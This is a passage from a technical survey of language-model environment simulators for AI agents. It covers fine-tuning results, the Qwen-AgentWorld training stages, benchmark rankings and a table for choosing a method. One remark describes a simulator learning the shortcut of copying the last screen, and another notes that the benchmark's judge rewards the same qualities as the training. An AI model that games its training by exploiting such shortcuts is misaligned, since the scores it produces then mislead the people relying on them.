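Training added 16 points and put a very small model ahead of models perhaps a hundred times its size. But the lead is small enough that it could be chance. With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen3.5-397B reached 43.5%, seven fewer correct calls out of 400 than the trained model.

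Most of the 16-point improvement also came from easy cases. On calls where nothing changed, the model correctly returned the same state 51% of the time before training and 99% after. It barely improved on calls with three to six changes, and its accuracy, like that of all seven general-purpose models, was close to zero at five changes. On calls with seven or more changes, it did worse than six of those seven models. Adding examples with written-out reasoning didn't help, and in an earlier run with 5,000 examples it lowered accuracy from 35.0% to 30.3%.

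The mix of training examples also mattered. A version trained only on calls that change something scored 47.5%, higher than the model Liu and colleagues chose, and was right on 32% of the calls with seven or more changes. But it never produced the right reply for calls that failed or changed nothing. A planner that reads only the predicted records might do better with this version, while an agent that reads the replies would be badly misled.

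### Training a general simulator

The Qwen Team tried to train one simulator for many environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes two models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, that cover all seven kinds of environment in AgentWorldBench. Training had three stages:

1. The models read more than ten million recorded sessions, together with texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. Replies that merely repeat the request counted for only 5% of their normal weight, since they teach a simulator very little.
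2. The models learned to reason about the next state before writing it, from 7,094 examples that a judge had selected.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 92,000 sessions rewarded predictions that a judge model marked highly, with a small part of the reward coming from programs that check the answer.

Reinforcement learning collapsed when the researchers trained on several turns from the same session, so they used one turn from each. They also removed turns on phones, browsers and desktops where the screen stayed the same, usually because the system was slow to respond. Otherwise the model might have learned to copy the last screen, the same shortcut that a copy baseline exposes. But removing these turns may lead the model to expect every tap to change the screen.

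During the third stage, the smaller model's factuality score rose by 11.3%, more than its score for any of the other four qualities, but factuality was still its weakest quality at the end. The larger model led narrowly on AgentWorldBench, but this is the test on which the training should help most, because the benchmark's judge scores the same five qualities that the training rewarded, in the same kinds of environment. The benchmark's tasks do come from separate sources.

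Models trained as simulators did less well on GlobeBench. Of the twenty models tested, Qwen-AgentWorld ranked 15th and Patronus AI's own simulator ranked 19th. General-purpose models with no specific training in simulation took all of the top places.

This shows that training a model as a simulator doesn't make it the best choice for an unfamiliar environment. In GlobeBench's long audits, general ability seems to matter more than practice at predicting terminals and web pages. The training may still have helped. Saban and colleagues did not test the models from which the two simulators were trained, so either simulator might have improved a great deal and still ranked low because it started far behind the largest models.

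A simulator's rank alone can be misleading about how much training helped. On EnvSimBench, training on 5,000 examples raised the score of Liu and colleagues' small model from 29.5% to 35.0%, which would still have placed it seventh of eight, ahead of only DeepSeek-V3.2. To measure what training did for the two simulators on GlobeBench, someone would have to run their base models on the same 1,632 items.

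### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on where the simulator's errors come from and how much recorded experience is available.

| Situation | What to try first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The software is new or has changed, and good documentation exists | Retrieve the relevant pages into the prompt | The model can still misapply what it reads |
| The agent will work in one environment for a long time | Store real transitions and retrieve similar ones | Little help at the start, and similar wording can hide a different outcome |
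| The state is made of records and numbers, and the rules are known or can be tested | Have the model write a program and check it against recorded transitions | Missing or outdated rules, and open-ended text |
| The environment is stable, and tens of thousands of sessions are available | Fine-tune a small model, including bad actions in the data | Weak on open-ended replies and on agents unlike those in the data |
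| A fine-tuned simulator keeps repeating certain mistakes | Add notes about those mistakes to its prompt | Irrelevant notes make it worse |
| One simulator has to cover many kinds of environment | Start with the strongest general-purpose model available, and train one only with a very large budget | No test yet shows that a trained one does better on unfamiliar rules |
| The result depends on live data, such as search results | Read from the real system | Only works for actions that change nothing |
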